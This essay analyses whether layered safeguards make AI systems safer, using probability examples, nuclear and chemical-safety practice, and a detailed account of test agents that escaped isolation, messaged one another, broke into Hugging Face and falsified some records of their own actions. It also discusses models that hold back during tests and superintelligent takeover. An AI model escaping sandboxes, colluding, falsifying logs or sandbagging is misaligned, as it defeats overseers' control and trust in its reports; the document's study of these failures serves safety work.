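Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument in *AI Safety* (2024). They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk, she will climb higher before falling and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

They think AI safety measures could have the same effect. Their argument has four premises:

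1. A serious AI failure will happen. They suggest counting an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they delay it.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The view that extra safeguards can increase risk would apply to layered AI safeguards if they prevented small failures while developers went on building more powerful systems. It doesn't apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

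The argument's weakest premise is that failure is certain. Suppose an AI system without safeguards will definitely fail soon and kill 10,000 people. With safeguards, it may fail later and kill a million. If the later failure is certain, the safeguards increase the number of deaths a hundredfold. If its probability is below 1%, they reduce expected deaths. Whether safeguards increase risk therefore depends on whether they prevent failures or only postpone them.

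Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to keep the probability of failure that low. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and preventing harm takes precise control, which causing it may not require. As the possible harm grows without limit, the acceptable probability of failure shrinks towards zero. They also consider the replies that people might learn from failures or gain enough from AI to justify the risk, and that safeguards might limit the damage when a failure comes. They think both replies face serious difficulties, though a safeguard that limits damage directly challenges their second premise. For example, a sandbox that confines a powerful agent to a copy of the records protects the originals if the agent fails, even if it also helps AI become more powerful.

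Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that most people would reject. The argument does not establish that AI is like the doomed climber, but the danger it describes is real for a developer that treats every month without an accident as permission to build something more powerful.

### Evidence from AI systems

Direct evidence shows that defences in machine learning can interfere with each other. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on how a defence against one risk affects a model's vulnerability to others, and found that it can increase or decrease that vulnerability. They conjecture that much of this comes from overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely, and from memorising those examples. They used this conjecture to predict two unexplored interactions, and their experiments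 confirmed both.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it, can make the model harder to fool. But *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing interactions between defences and risks, reports that this training can also increase privacy and fairness risks. Combining several defences can make them less effective or the model less useful.

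These results are about safeguards that change the model, and about risks such as leaked training data. They give developers a good reason to test safeguards together, but they don't show that putting a monitor outside a sandbox would make a catastrophe more likely.

There is much less evidence that AI safeguards encourage people to take more risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws an analogy with cars, whose safety features may lead people to drive more dangerously. *Alignment Backfire* proposes that efforts to align language models also move risk somewhere less visible, but its examples of risk compensation come from roads and sport. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* includes a test of whether language models choose riskier options after reading about a new safety rule. Even a clear result would show only how the models respond to invented scenarios, not what the people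 who deploy them decide.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a more specific way this could happen. Some AI agents can undo the completed steps of a task when a later step fails. If mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let an agent act on a guess about what the user wants instead of stopping to ask. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of tasks and a new undo system reverses 90% of those mistakes, so that only 0.1% of tasks end in lasting damage. If the developer then lets mistakes rise to 5% of tasks, lasting damage rises to 0.5%. Users are still better off than before the undo system, but they have lost almost half of the improvement. The paper recommends recording every reversal against the agent responsible, much as aviation records near misses. Its argument is based on reasoning about developers' incentives, and it does not measure their behaviour.

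It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in was a case of risk compensation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI may have reduced them because it trusted the sandbox. But it may have done so anyway, because it was testing the models' hacking abilities and a model that refuses to hack would be useless for that.

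Social shirking may also explain part of what happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Staff may have assumed that someone else would deal with the signs, or they may have been too busy or not understood what they were seeing. Neither account establishes that having several safeguards made staff less careful.

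## The view that many weak safeguards cannot replace a solution

An extra safeguard can be harmless and still do almost nothing against a capable enough opponent. Some people therefore think that no number of weak safeguards can make up for not having solved alignment. Their argument has four steps:

1. A capable opponent looks for a path through every layer, and so brings together failures that would rarely coincide by chance.
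2. If each layer is too weak to trouble this opponent, adding more of them achieves almost nothing.
3. An AI system more capable than its overseers would be such an opponent if it wanted something they were trying to prevent.
4. Anyone who builds such a system must therefore solve alignment first, so that it doesn't want to get past the layers.

It isn't obvious what "solve" means here. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* acknowledges that the usual standard is hazy. Its definition requires, in part, that people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence (AI smarter and more capable than humans) from superintelligent agents.

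### How an opponent lines up the holes

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares accidents with deliberate attacks. Its example is a hypothetical program that accepts one kilobyte of data at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the program won't receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input and send it on the first day.

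A layer's failure rate therefore depends on who chooses the inputs. In the billing example, one harmful request in 100 gets past both the agent's training and its filter. An opponent who finds a few of those requests can send only those, and then both layers fail every time.

This leads to an objection to Dung and Mai, who compared alignment techniques by the failure modes they share. If an intelligent opponent can make two failures happen together, it hardly matters that they normally don't. The objection is partly right, because a low correlation shows only that joint failures are rare, and an opponent may need just one. But that one has to exist and the opponent has to find it, so it is still worth asking whether two layers share a weakness. Dung and Mai also didn't ignore intelligent opponents, since their seven failure modes include deception and collusion.

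How much an extra layer slows the search depends on what the opponent learns from failed attempts. A lock with three dials of 100 numbers each has a million combinations, and a thief may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, he needs at most 300 tries. Adding a fourth dial raises the maximum to 100 million tries without the clicks, but only to 400 with them. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that layered safeguards against AI misuse help a lot against ordinary attacks but are much weaker against attacks designed to get past them.

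Defenders of layering can reply that an agent searching for a way past the safeguards risks being caught. Suppose each attempt to get out of a sandbox has a 1% chance of success, and a monitor catches 20% of the failed attempts, after which the company shuts the agent down. The agent then has only about a 5% chance of getting out before it is caught (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2)). Without the monitor, it could keep trying until it succeeded. The reply is weaker if the agent can practise somewhere unmonitored, or can work out a path without trying it.

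### Layers too weak to matter

OscarD thinks that a skilled enough attacker may be able to overcome any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort. For example, even if an organisation had correctly configured consumer-grade firewalls, antivirus software and access controls, a state's hackers could still get in through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Chris Leong, commenting on the essay, compared such layers to six children lined up in front of a tank.

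The number of layers a developer needs rises steeply as the opponent improves. If the layers fail independently, these are the numbers needed to stop 99% of attempts:

| Attempts that each layer stops | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |

A developer might manage to build seven layers, but nobody will build 459, and making that many fail independently would be very hard. Leong's children aren't in the table because each has no chance of stopping the tank, so six of them together have no chance either.

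Leong's comparison holds only if AI safeguards are as weak against a capable AI system as children are against a tank, which is disputed. Six anti-tank mines in a row, by contrast, would be a good example of defence in depth. OscarD himself thinks that weak layers could still be very useful if their failures were less correlated, even if each had only a small chance of blocking an attack or made it only slightly harder.

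Leong also said it would be odd to speak of defence in depth if most of the protection came from a few layers. Suppose one layer stops half of an opponent's attempts and ten others stop 1% each. The strong layer alone lets through 50%, and all eleven together let through about 45%. A company that advertised eleven layers would give a very misleading picture of where its safety came from.

Some defences protect separate areas rather than backing each other up. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* proposes defences in cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure. If a hostile AI system could take over by winning in any one of these areas, each additional area would give it another chance. If each defence independently holds 90% of the time, all three hold only 73% of the time. The paper acknowledges that one decisive victory could break the framework, but still rates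 a multi-layered strategy as the most promising. For that strategy to work, each area would need several layers of its own.

### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

In his 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky describes two ways of thinking about defence. *Ordinary paranoia* means imagining attacks and blocking them. A *security mindset* also involves asking which assumptions the defence depends on, and redesigning the system to depend on fewer of them.

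His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. He could then encrypt that key with a second hidden key, and continue until he had hidden seven. But an intruder who has read the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other keys would not stop him. The extra code for hiding the fourth key might even contain the bug that let the intruder in.

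Someone with a security mindset would have the computer store a *hash* of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. An intruder who reads the entire disk still doesn't have the passwords, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

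Yudkowsky thinks people who stack weak defences often overestimate them. He imagines an amateur who encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes, one after another, assuming nobody could break all twenty. Yudkowsky expects an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon.

He accepts having several lines of defence. Besides hashing passwords, he would restrict access to the file of hashes, in case someone has secretly broken the hash, and take a further precaution for users who choose weak passwords. But he wants a main line of defence that should hold by itself, with fallbacks that don't make the system harder to understand. That is close to zeshen's view of safety engineering. The two could agree about passwords and still disagree about what to do when nobody can build the main line of defence.

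Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. A system that might suddenly become much more capable should suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than rely on an operator to notice and press a button in time. He also prefers a list of permitted methods to a list of forbidden ones. The billing company, for example, could let its agent run only approved commands, so that safety wouldn't depend on someone having thought of every destructive command.

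Yudkowsky wants something more basic than these restraints. He argues that if an AI system would hurt people as soon as it became powerful enough, its designers have already made a serious mistake and should build a different system instead of trying to block every route to harm. But hashing already existed as a way to protect passwords when he wrote about them, whereas nobody has an equally dependable method for giving an AI system the right goals. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his sequel to the dialogue, discusses systems so new that their builders would have to invent their own best practices, which he calls "serious business".

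### An opponent more capable than its overseers

The comparison with computer security is more worrying if the AI system is smarter than the people defending against it. Yudkowsky warns in *AI safety mindset* that such a system may pursue its aims in clever ways its designers didn't foresee. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the result would be human extinction. According to *Book Review*, a condensed account of the book, they mean this literally, but only for superintelligence built under anything like present conditions with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agrees, except that he would say everyone "probably" dies.

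Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a difficult space mission. As Adler explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until their craft enters its atmosphere, when it is too late to correct a mistake. NASA seems to have lost the Mars Polar Lander in this way. They think controlling a superintelligence would be harder still. Developers can test their safeguards on systems that can't yet defeat them, but may learn little from those tests about a system that can. Bowman's bumpers, which rely on catching a failed attempt at alignment and trying again, wouldn't help if a failure left nobody able to try again.

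A review in Lawfare finds the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions:

- How hard is alignment?
- Would a misaligned AI system succeed in overthrowing humanity?
- What will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system?

If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, superhuman systems may have no reason to attack the safeguards. Some people go further and reject the comparison with computer security, because a training process isn't trying to defeat the developer. On their view, a security mindset is appropriate only once training has produced a misaligned system. This is a good reason to doubt that a misaligned system is inevitable. But sandboxes and monitors are there partly in case training does produce one, and the argument gives no reason to think they would work against it.

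The question of what happens first matters more for layering. Each layer might stop an AI system of roughly human ability half the time, in which case seven independent layers would stop 99% of its attempts. People would also have some advantages over it, because they control the hardware, can read its logs, and can run the same test on it many times. None of this guarantees success. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face. Still, layers that would be hopeless against a superintelligence could be adequate against a weaker system.

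### One strong argument or many weak ones

OscarD prefers one strong safety argument to several vaguer ones. According to *Security Mindset*, a strong argument for a system's security has few assumptions, each very certain, and its conclusion is a meaningful guarantee. The number of assumptions matters because any of them could be wrong. If an argument has three independent assumptions, each 99% certain, there is a 97% chance that all of them are true. With thirty such assumptions, the chance falls to 74%.

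As OscarD concedes, even a strong argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this can matter for a catastrophe that experts consider very unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the experts' argument is sound. Their calculation gives only the probability of X given A. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

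Suppose a developer argues that the risk of disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the developer's calculation would hardly change the total, as with the sandbox that might have an undiscovered flaw.

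A 1% chance of a flaw isn't very pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

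A physics laboratory near New York ran its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider for five years based on a flawed safety report. The report relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for a very long time without destroying the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom then pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their own analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the report's conclusion was probably right even though its argument was unsound.

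A flaw in a safety argument would be more dangerous if the argument were about a hostile AI system rather than a particle collider, because the AI system might look for the flaw. If the risk when the argument is flawed were 90% instead of 10%, the total risk in the developer's example would be about one in 110.

Several arguments can be better than one if each covers the cases where the others fail. Ord and colleagues admire an analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. It gave three reasons to think this wouldn't happen:

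1. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would decay rapidly.
2. A black hole that didn't decay would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous in a way that those made by cosmic rays are not, and current physics suggests it couldn't.
3. If it somehow did both, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or belong to a type that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

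Suppose the AI developer finds a second argument that also has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the two are independent, both are flawed in one case in 10,000, and the total risk falls from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. But if half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from a shared assumption, such as that the model isn't hiding its intentions, the second argument only halves the total risk, to about one in 2,000.

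The same problem applies to a large collection of vague arguments. Ten independent arguments, each with a 50% chance of being flawed, have only about a 0.1% chance of all being flawed, which beats a single argument with a 1% chance of a flaw. But a 1% chance that all ten share a flaw would cancel this advantage, and it is hard to be confident that vague arguments don't share one. OscarD's preference therefore makes sense when the choice is between one clear argument and many vague ones. Still, Ord and colleagues' work gives a developer good reason to look for a second clear argument even after finding the first.

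Ord and colleagues' formula also lowers the estimates of people who are almost certain of disaster. Suppose an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's puts the risk of extinction at 99%, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then about 72%, which is terrible but well short of certainty. Middling estimates change much less. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, so Ord and colleagues' warning matters most for a developer that claims to have made the risk negligible.

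### Has layering drawn effort away from alignment?

OscarD also worries that aligning a superintelligence may seem so hard that most people in AI safety don't really try, and instead build lots of smaller, less consequential defences. They would be productive, but the main problem would remain unsolved.

A count of researchers isn't enough to show that layering is displacing work on alignment. Suppose the field grows from 100 people to 400, while the number working on superhuman alignment grows from 10 to 20. Their share has halved, but layering has displaced alignment work only if some of the 300 newcomers would otherwise have done it. An engineer who builds sandboxes probably wouldn't have become an alignment theorist. Better evidence would be researchers who left alignment for smaller problems and gave its difficulty as their reason, or funders who cut their alignment grants when they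 began to pay for other layers.

The evidence shows more clearly that alignment research is neglected than that other work has displaced it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400 people. It found very little research anywhere that addressed the core difficulties and came with a plan for solving them within five years. These figures are old and describe a single moment, so they can't show whether anyone had moved to other work. The essay instead attributes the team's small size to a shortage of great alignment researchers, saying that OpenAI wanted to hire more.

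Kapoor and Narayanan make nearly the opposite complaint, that alignment gets far too large a share of the attention and money. Both complaints could be right, because a company can spend heavily on making today's models behave well and do little about superhuman ones. OscarD's worry is plausible, but for now it is a guess about motives. He offers no data on displacement and doesn't ask anyone to change what they work on.

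### If nobody has a solution

The most obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that he is comparing layers with a solution that doesn't exist. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), doubts that one brilliant idea will ever solve AI safety. He expects it to take defence in depth and a lot of work on safety infrastructure, before and after developers release their systems. If he is right, it would be a mistake for a developer to wait for a single insight.

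Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument can answer that if there is no solution, nobody should build a superintelligence yet. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* discusses delaying it everywhere until its alignment is guaranteed. In their book's online *Resources for Chapter 12*, Yudkowsky and Soares list the objection that nobody will ever be able to prove that a superintelligence is safe, so people will have to take some risk. That is probably true of proof in the strict sense, but it doesn't make any particular risk acceptable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would still be very high by the standards Ord and colleagues apply to particle colliders.

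Like Bowman, OscarD hopes that weaker AI systems will do much of the safety research. He describes this as getting them to "do our homework for us", and he suspects it is the main reasonable plan. If layers can control those weaker systems, layering could provide time to find a solution.

Barak is sceptical of this too. He doesn't expect a clear gap between the arrival of AI systems that can do expert-level research on their own and the large-scale use of powerful AI agents. Without that gap, developers would be relying on the agents before the research was finished. People would also have to check the research, and a secretly misaligned system could give them a method with a subtle flaw that they might not notice.

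The plan also depends on how fast the systems improve during the research. Suppose the layers have a 2% chance of failing catastrophically in the first year, and the research takes five years. If the risk stays at 2% a year, the chance of a catastrophe over the five years is about 10%. If the systems become more capable and the risk doubles every year, it is about 51%. A developer that wanted AI to do the research would therefore be much safer if it stopped making its systems more capable until the research was done.

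## How to tell a working layer from a reassuring one

A refinery may surround one storage tank with dozens of safeguards, including alarms, valves, walls, warning signs and training courses. If engineers gave each one a failure rate and multiplied the rates together, almost any tank would look safe. Chemical engineers therefore use layer of protection analysis, in which they count a safeguard only if it is an *independent protection layer*. It must be able to prevent the accident by itself, without depending on whatever started the trouble or on any other layer they count. People must also be able to audit it through inspections, tests and records.

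Suppose the controller that fills a tank fails once every ten years, and the tank then overflows unless something stops it. An alarm alerts an operator, who prevents the overflow nine times in ten. A separate shut-off valve works 99 times in 100. The tank should then overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm uses the same level gauge as the controller, a stuck gauge disables both. Engineers then leave the alarm out of the calculation, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years. They keep the alarm in place, since it may still help when something other than the gauge has failed. They normally leave warning signs and training courses out of the calculation too.

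AI developers could treat their own lists of safeguards in the same way. Nuclear security and the AI incidents of 2026 suggest some further questions, which makes six in all:

1. Which threat does the layer answer?
2. Could it stop that threat if the other layers had failed?
3. Does it depend on anything that another layer depends on?
4. Has anyone measured it under realistic conditions?
5. Can an outsider check it?
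6. Is it switched on where the danger is?

### Naming the threat

How well a guard force or a filter works depends on who is attacking, so nuclear regulators set a *design basis threat*, which specifies the size and skill of the attack that a defence must defeat. Bunn explains that this threat varies with the danger a site poses. US nuclear weapons facilities must be able to defeat a larger attack than commercial power plants must, and regulators set no design basis threat for some lower-risk sites.

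Bunn calls the choice of a design basis threat inevitably political. A larger threat costs the operators more, and a smaller one leaves the public with more risk. The NRC raised the threat for US power plants in April 2003, after a highly contentious process. It kept the details secret, but Bunn passes on reports that the new threat was still far smaller than the four teams of four or five attackers who struck on 11 September 2001. A design basis threat can therefore be too small, but the people who set it still know which attacks they have decided not to defend against.

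Engineers sometimes design for the worst credible accident so that they don't have to analyse every smaller one. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of a nuclear plant designed for the largest credible tsunami. Drawing on long experience with software for aircraft and other critical systems, they doubt that a list of such worst cases could easily cover everything an AI system might meet. They also think the early work of identifying dangers deserves the most attention. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by software failing to meet its safety requirements; the problems were in the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

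The billing company could write down that its sandbox must hold for eight hours against one agent that is as good at finding software flaws as a skilled professional. Staff can test whether the sandbox meets that requirement. They can also question whether it describes the right threat, and someone might point out that the company runs 500 agents at a time.

### Measuring what gets through

To find out whether a layer can work alone, a company has to test it with the others switched off, somewhere failure does no damage. The company also has to test a second layer on whatever gets past the first, to see whether the two share a weakness.

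Suppose the billing agent issues a destructive command in one task out of 1,000. A filter and a human reviewer each miss 10% of these commands. The company multiplies these rates and reports that a destructive command gets through once in 100,000 tasks. The covariance rule gives a reason to doubt this, so an engineer runs 1,000 destructive commands through the filter and gives the reviewer the 100 that the filter misses, mixed in with ordinary work. The reviewer misses 40 of them, so the correct figure is one in 25,000 tasks.

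The engineer then notices that the reviewer goes home at night, when the agent does a quarter of its tasks. Across the whole day, 55% of the destructive commands that pass the filter also get past the reviewer (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 100%), so a destructive command gets past both layers in about one in 18,000 tasks. The engineer made both corrections by measuring the right thing and checking the staff rota, without needing a better model of the agent.

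Bloomfield and Rushby think it is very hard to say how much diverse components help in a particular case, so they put more trust in a *guard*, a simple, separate component that checks the main one as it runs. A reactor's guards monitor a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and keep the plant within limits that engineers know to be safe, without needing a detailed model of the core. A guard for the billing agent might refuse any command that deletes more than ten records, whatever the agent's reasons.

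A guard of this kind works when checking an action is easier than choosing it. This holds for deleting records, but it is much less clear what would count as a safe region for an agent doing open-ended research. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby found in 2024 that the company and government AI safety frameworks they examined did not mention guards, diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjustments to the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's later four-layer scheme is an improvement in that respect.

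### Realistic tests

The mock attacks at US nuclear sites have had what Bunn calls enormous value, largely because they reveal weaknesses that the sites can then fix. Because the guards know they are being tested, the exercises are less good at revealing complacency about real attacks, which almost never happen.

OpenAI similarly uses models to attack its own barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. These results are embarrassing, but they are also the best evidence that the test was serious.

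A test in which every attack fails is harder to interpret. If 30 attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that attackers of the same kind succeed less than about 10% of the time. It has learned little about more capable attackers, so it should repeat the test whenever it trains a stronger model. A secretly misaligned model might also hold back when asked to attack its own sandbox.

Replaying old incidents is easier. In July 2026 OpenAI tested a new monitor on a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This test at least compares a layer with the safeguards that came before it. But the designers already knew what had gone wrong in each case, so the monitor may do worse on kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen.

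Developers also like to cite a long period without trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask how much such evidence adds to our prior belief, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its monitor works. In most months there is nothing to report, so a working monitor stays silent 80% of the time. A broken one always does. After a silent month, the probability that the monitor works is

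(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 88%.

After a month without alerts, the company is slightly less sure that its monitor works. If an engineer plants a harmless fake incident and the monitor reports it, the company at least knows that the monitor is running.

### What a safety case must show

In a safety case, a developer uses all of this evidence to argue that a system is safe, but only in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes that context as deployment, but AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also includes training. A safety case for a model that customers use with its filters on does not cover the same model in a hacking test with its filters off.

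Bloomfield and Rushby say a safety case should establish how safe a system is and how confident we can be in that judgement. For a critical function on an aircraft, the target might be a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Someone who is 95% confident in each such claim should expect about one in twenty to be wrong. Critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday software does, and Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this takes different methods of design and justification, rather than more effort with ordinary ones. Random testing and red-teaming, in which people play the attacker, give very low confidence when nobody understands how the model works inside.

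For a combination of layers, the case has to show more than that each layer works. Bloomfield and Rushby generally require each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. Imagine that the billing company establishes two claims:

- The sandbox blocks direct connections to the internet.
- The filter blocks harmful requests from users.

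Even if the agent can't reach the internet directly, it might still harm someone outside the company by going through another machine that it has permission to use. To show that its layers prevent this harm, the company has to show that every route to it passes through a working layer. It also has to show how often each layer fails on what the earlier ones let through, and that the layers don't share a power supply, a password, a log or a blind spot.

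The main dangers in writing such a case are complacency and a tendency to look for confirmation. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have people record doubts about particular claims, called *defeaters*. One example is "The agent might be able to alter the log that the monitor reads." Before the case is finished, someone has to refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Keeping the refuted doubts on file helps the next reviewer, who may have the same ones.

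Adding a safeguard also means reviewing the safety case again. If engineers add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they have to consider what happens when that system fails. A list of layers in an annual report has no place for this analysis, which is one reason the list can grow so easily.

### The Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tests OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. A very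 persistent research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was responsible for most of the attack.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to go through the safeguards one by one.

| Safeguard | State during the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | On | Failed |
| Isolation of agents from one another | On | Failed |
| Filters against dangerous hacking | Off, on purpose | None |
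| Instructions that tell released models to stay within bounds | Absent | None |
| Review of risky actions by a second model | Absent | None |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on these tests | None |
| Security alerts | On | Went off several times |
| Staff response | On | Did not prevent the break-in |

A list of OpenAI's safeguards could have included all eight, but four were not operating and both kinds of isolation failed. That left only the alerts and the people who responded to them.

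The alerts worked fairly well. On 27 June a security tool noticed suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. An alert on 5 July led to the discovery that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline and fixed the weakness the agents had used. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

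In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July alert did not know about the messages or how much they mattered. They repaired a broken service without realising they were dealing with a group of cooperating agents. Chemical engineers would count an alarm and the operator who answers it as one layer, because the alarm prevents nothing if the operator decides to carry on.

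Hugging Face detected the break-in first. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an alert flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's own systems that had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators made the connection on 20 July, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the break-in by investigating something else. Hugging Face might have worked it out anyway, since the name of an OpenAI machine had turned up in its investigation.

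#### The six questions

OpenAI designed the isolation with uncontrolled internet traffic and visits to forbidden sites in mind. It based the restrictions on its understanding of the threat at the time, and some tests needed limited access to outside software. It now advises other organisations to plan for agents that share discoveries and build on one another's work. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. In design basis threat terms, the original plan assumed too small a threat.

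Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. An agent trained to persist will probably look for another way to pass such tasks, so people might have predicted this behavior by looking more closely at the tests. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

The barriers isolating agents from the internet and from each other depended on the same internal service, so both failed when agents misused it. Anyone writing a safety case would also have found that the agents, despite having no direct internet access, could reach other systems that had it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that blocking direct access was not enough. Its new barriers around the sandbox and the wider cluster are meant to fail independently.

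Monitoring of written reasoning would have needed a similar check. METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained something false, though always on a small scale. A monitor that relies on those records is not fully independent of the agent it monitors.

OpenAI's findings support the case for switching on the missing layers. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that it uses for its released coding agent cut attempts to compromise systems outside the test by more than 99%. A second model that reviewed each risky action would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. But OpenAI produced these findings itself, after the event, and it had used hindsight to improve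 the monitor that it used in its investigation. If the current monitor had the same improvements, this incident is an easy test for it. Even with another alert, OpenAI might not have stopped the tests, because it had recently let them continue after two alerts.

#### How much outsiders could check

METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

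The larger limitation is the scope of METR's investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. METR's remit excluded the incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned repairs, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. Still, the public can learn a great deal from METR's report about what the agents did, but very little about why the layers around them failed.

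METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about keeping companies' goodwill.

### Two criticisms of the laboratories

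Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports on a briefing that Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI gave in Washington on 29 September. Chan said that models inside the laboratories have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this may have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name any. He also said that the safety tests laboratories publish may not represent the conditions in which they use their models. Chan and Manning are unlikely to be hostile to the laboratories, since they had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

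Both companies accept the facts. OpenAI left safeguards off to measure its models' full capabilities. Anthropic has said that its Claude models, also in testing, were running without the public versions' monitoring and filters when they broke into three companies' systems.

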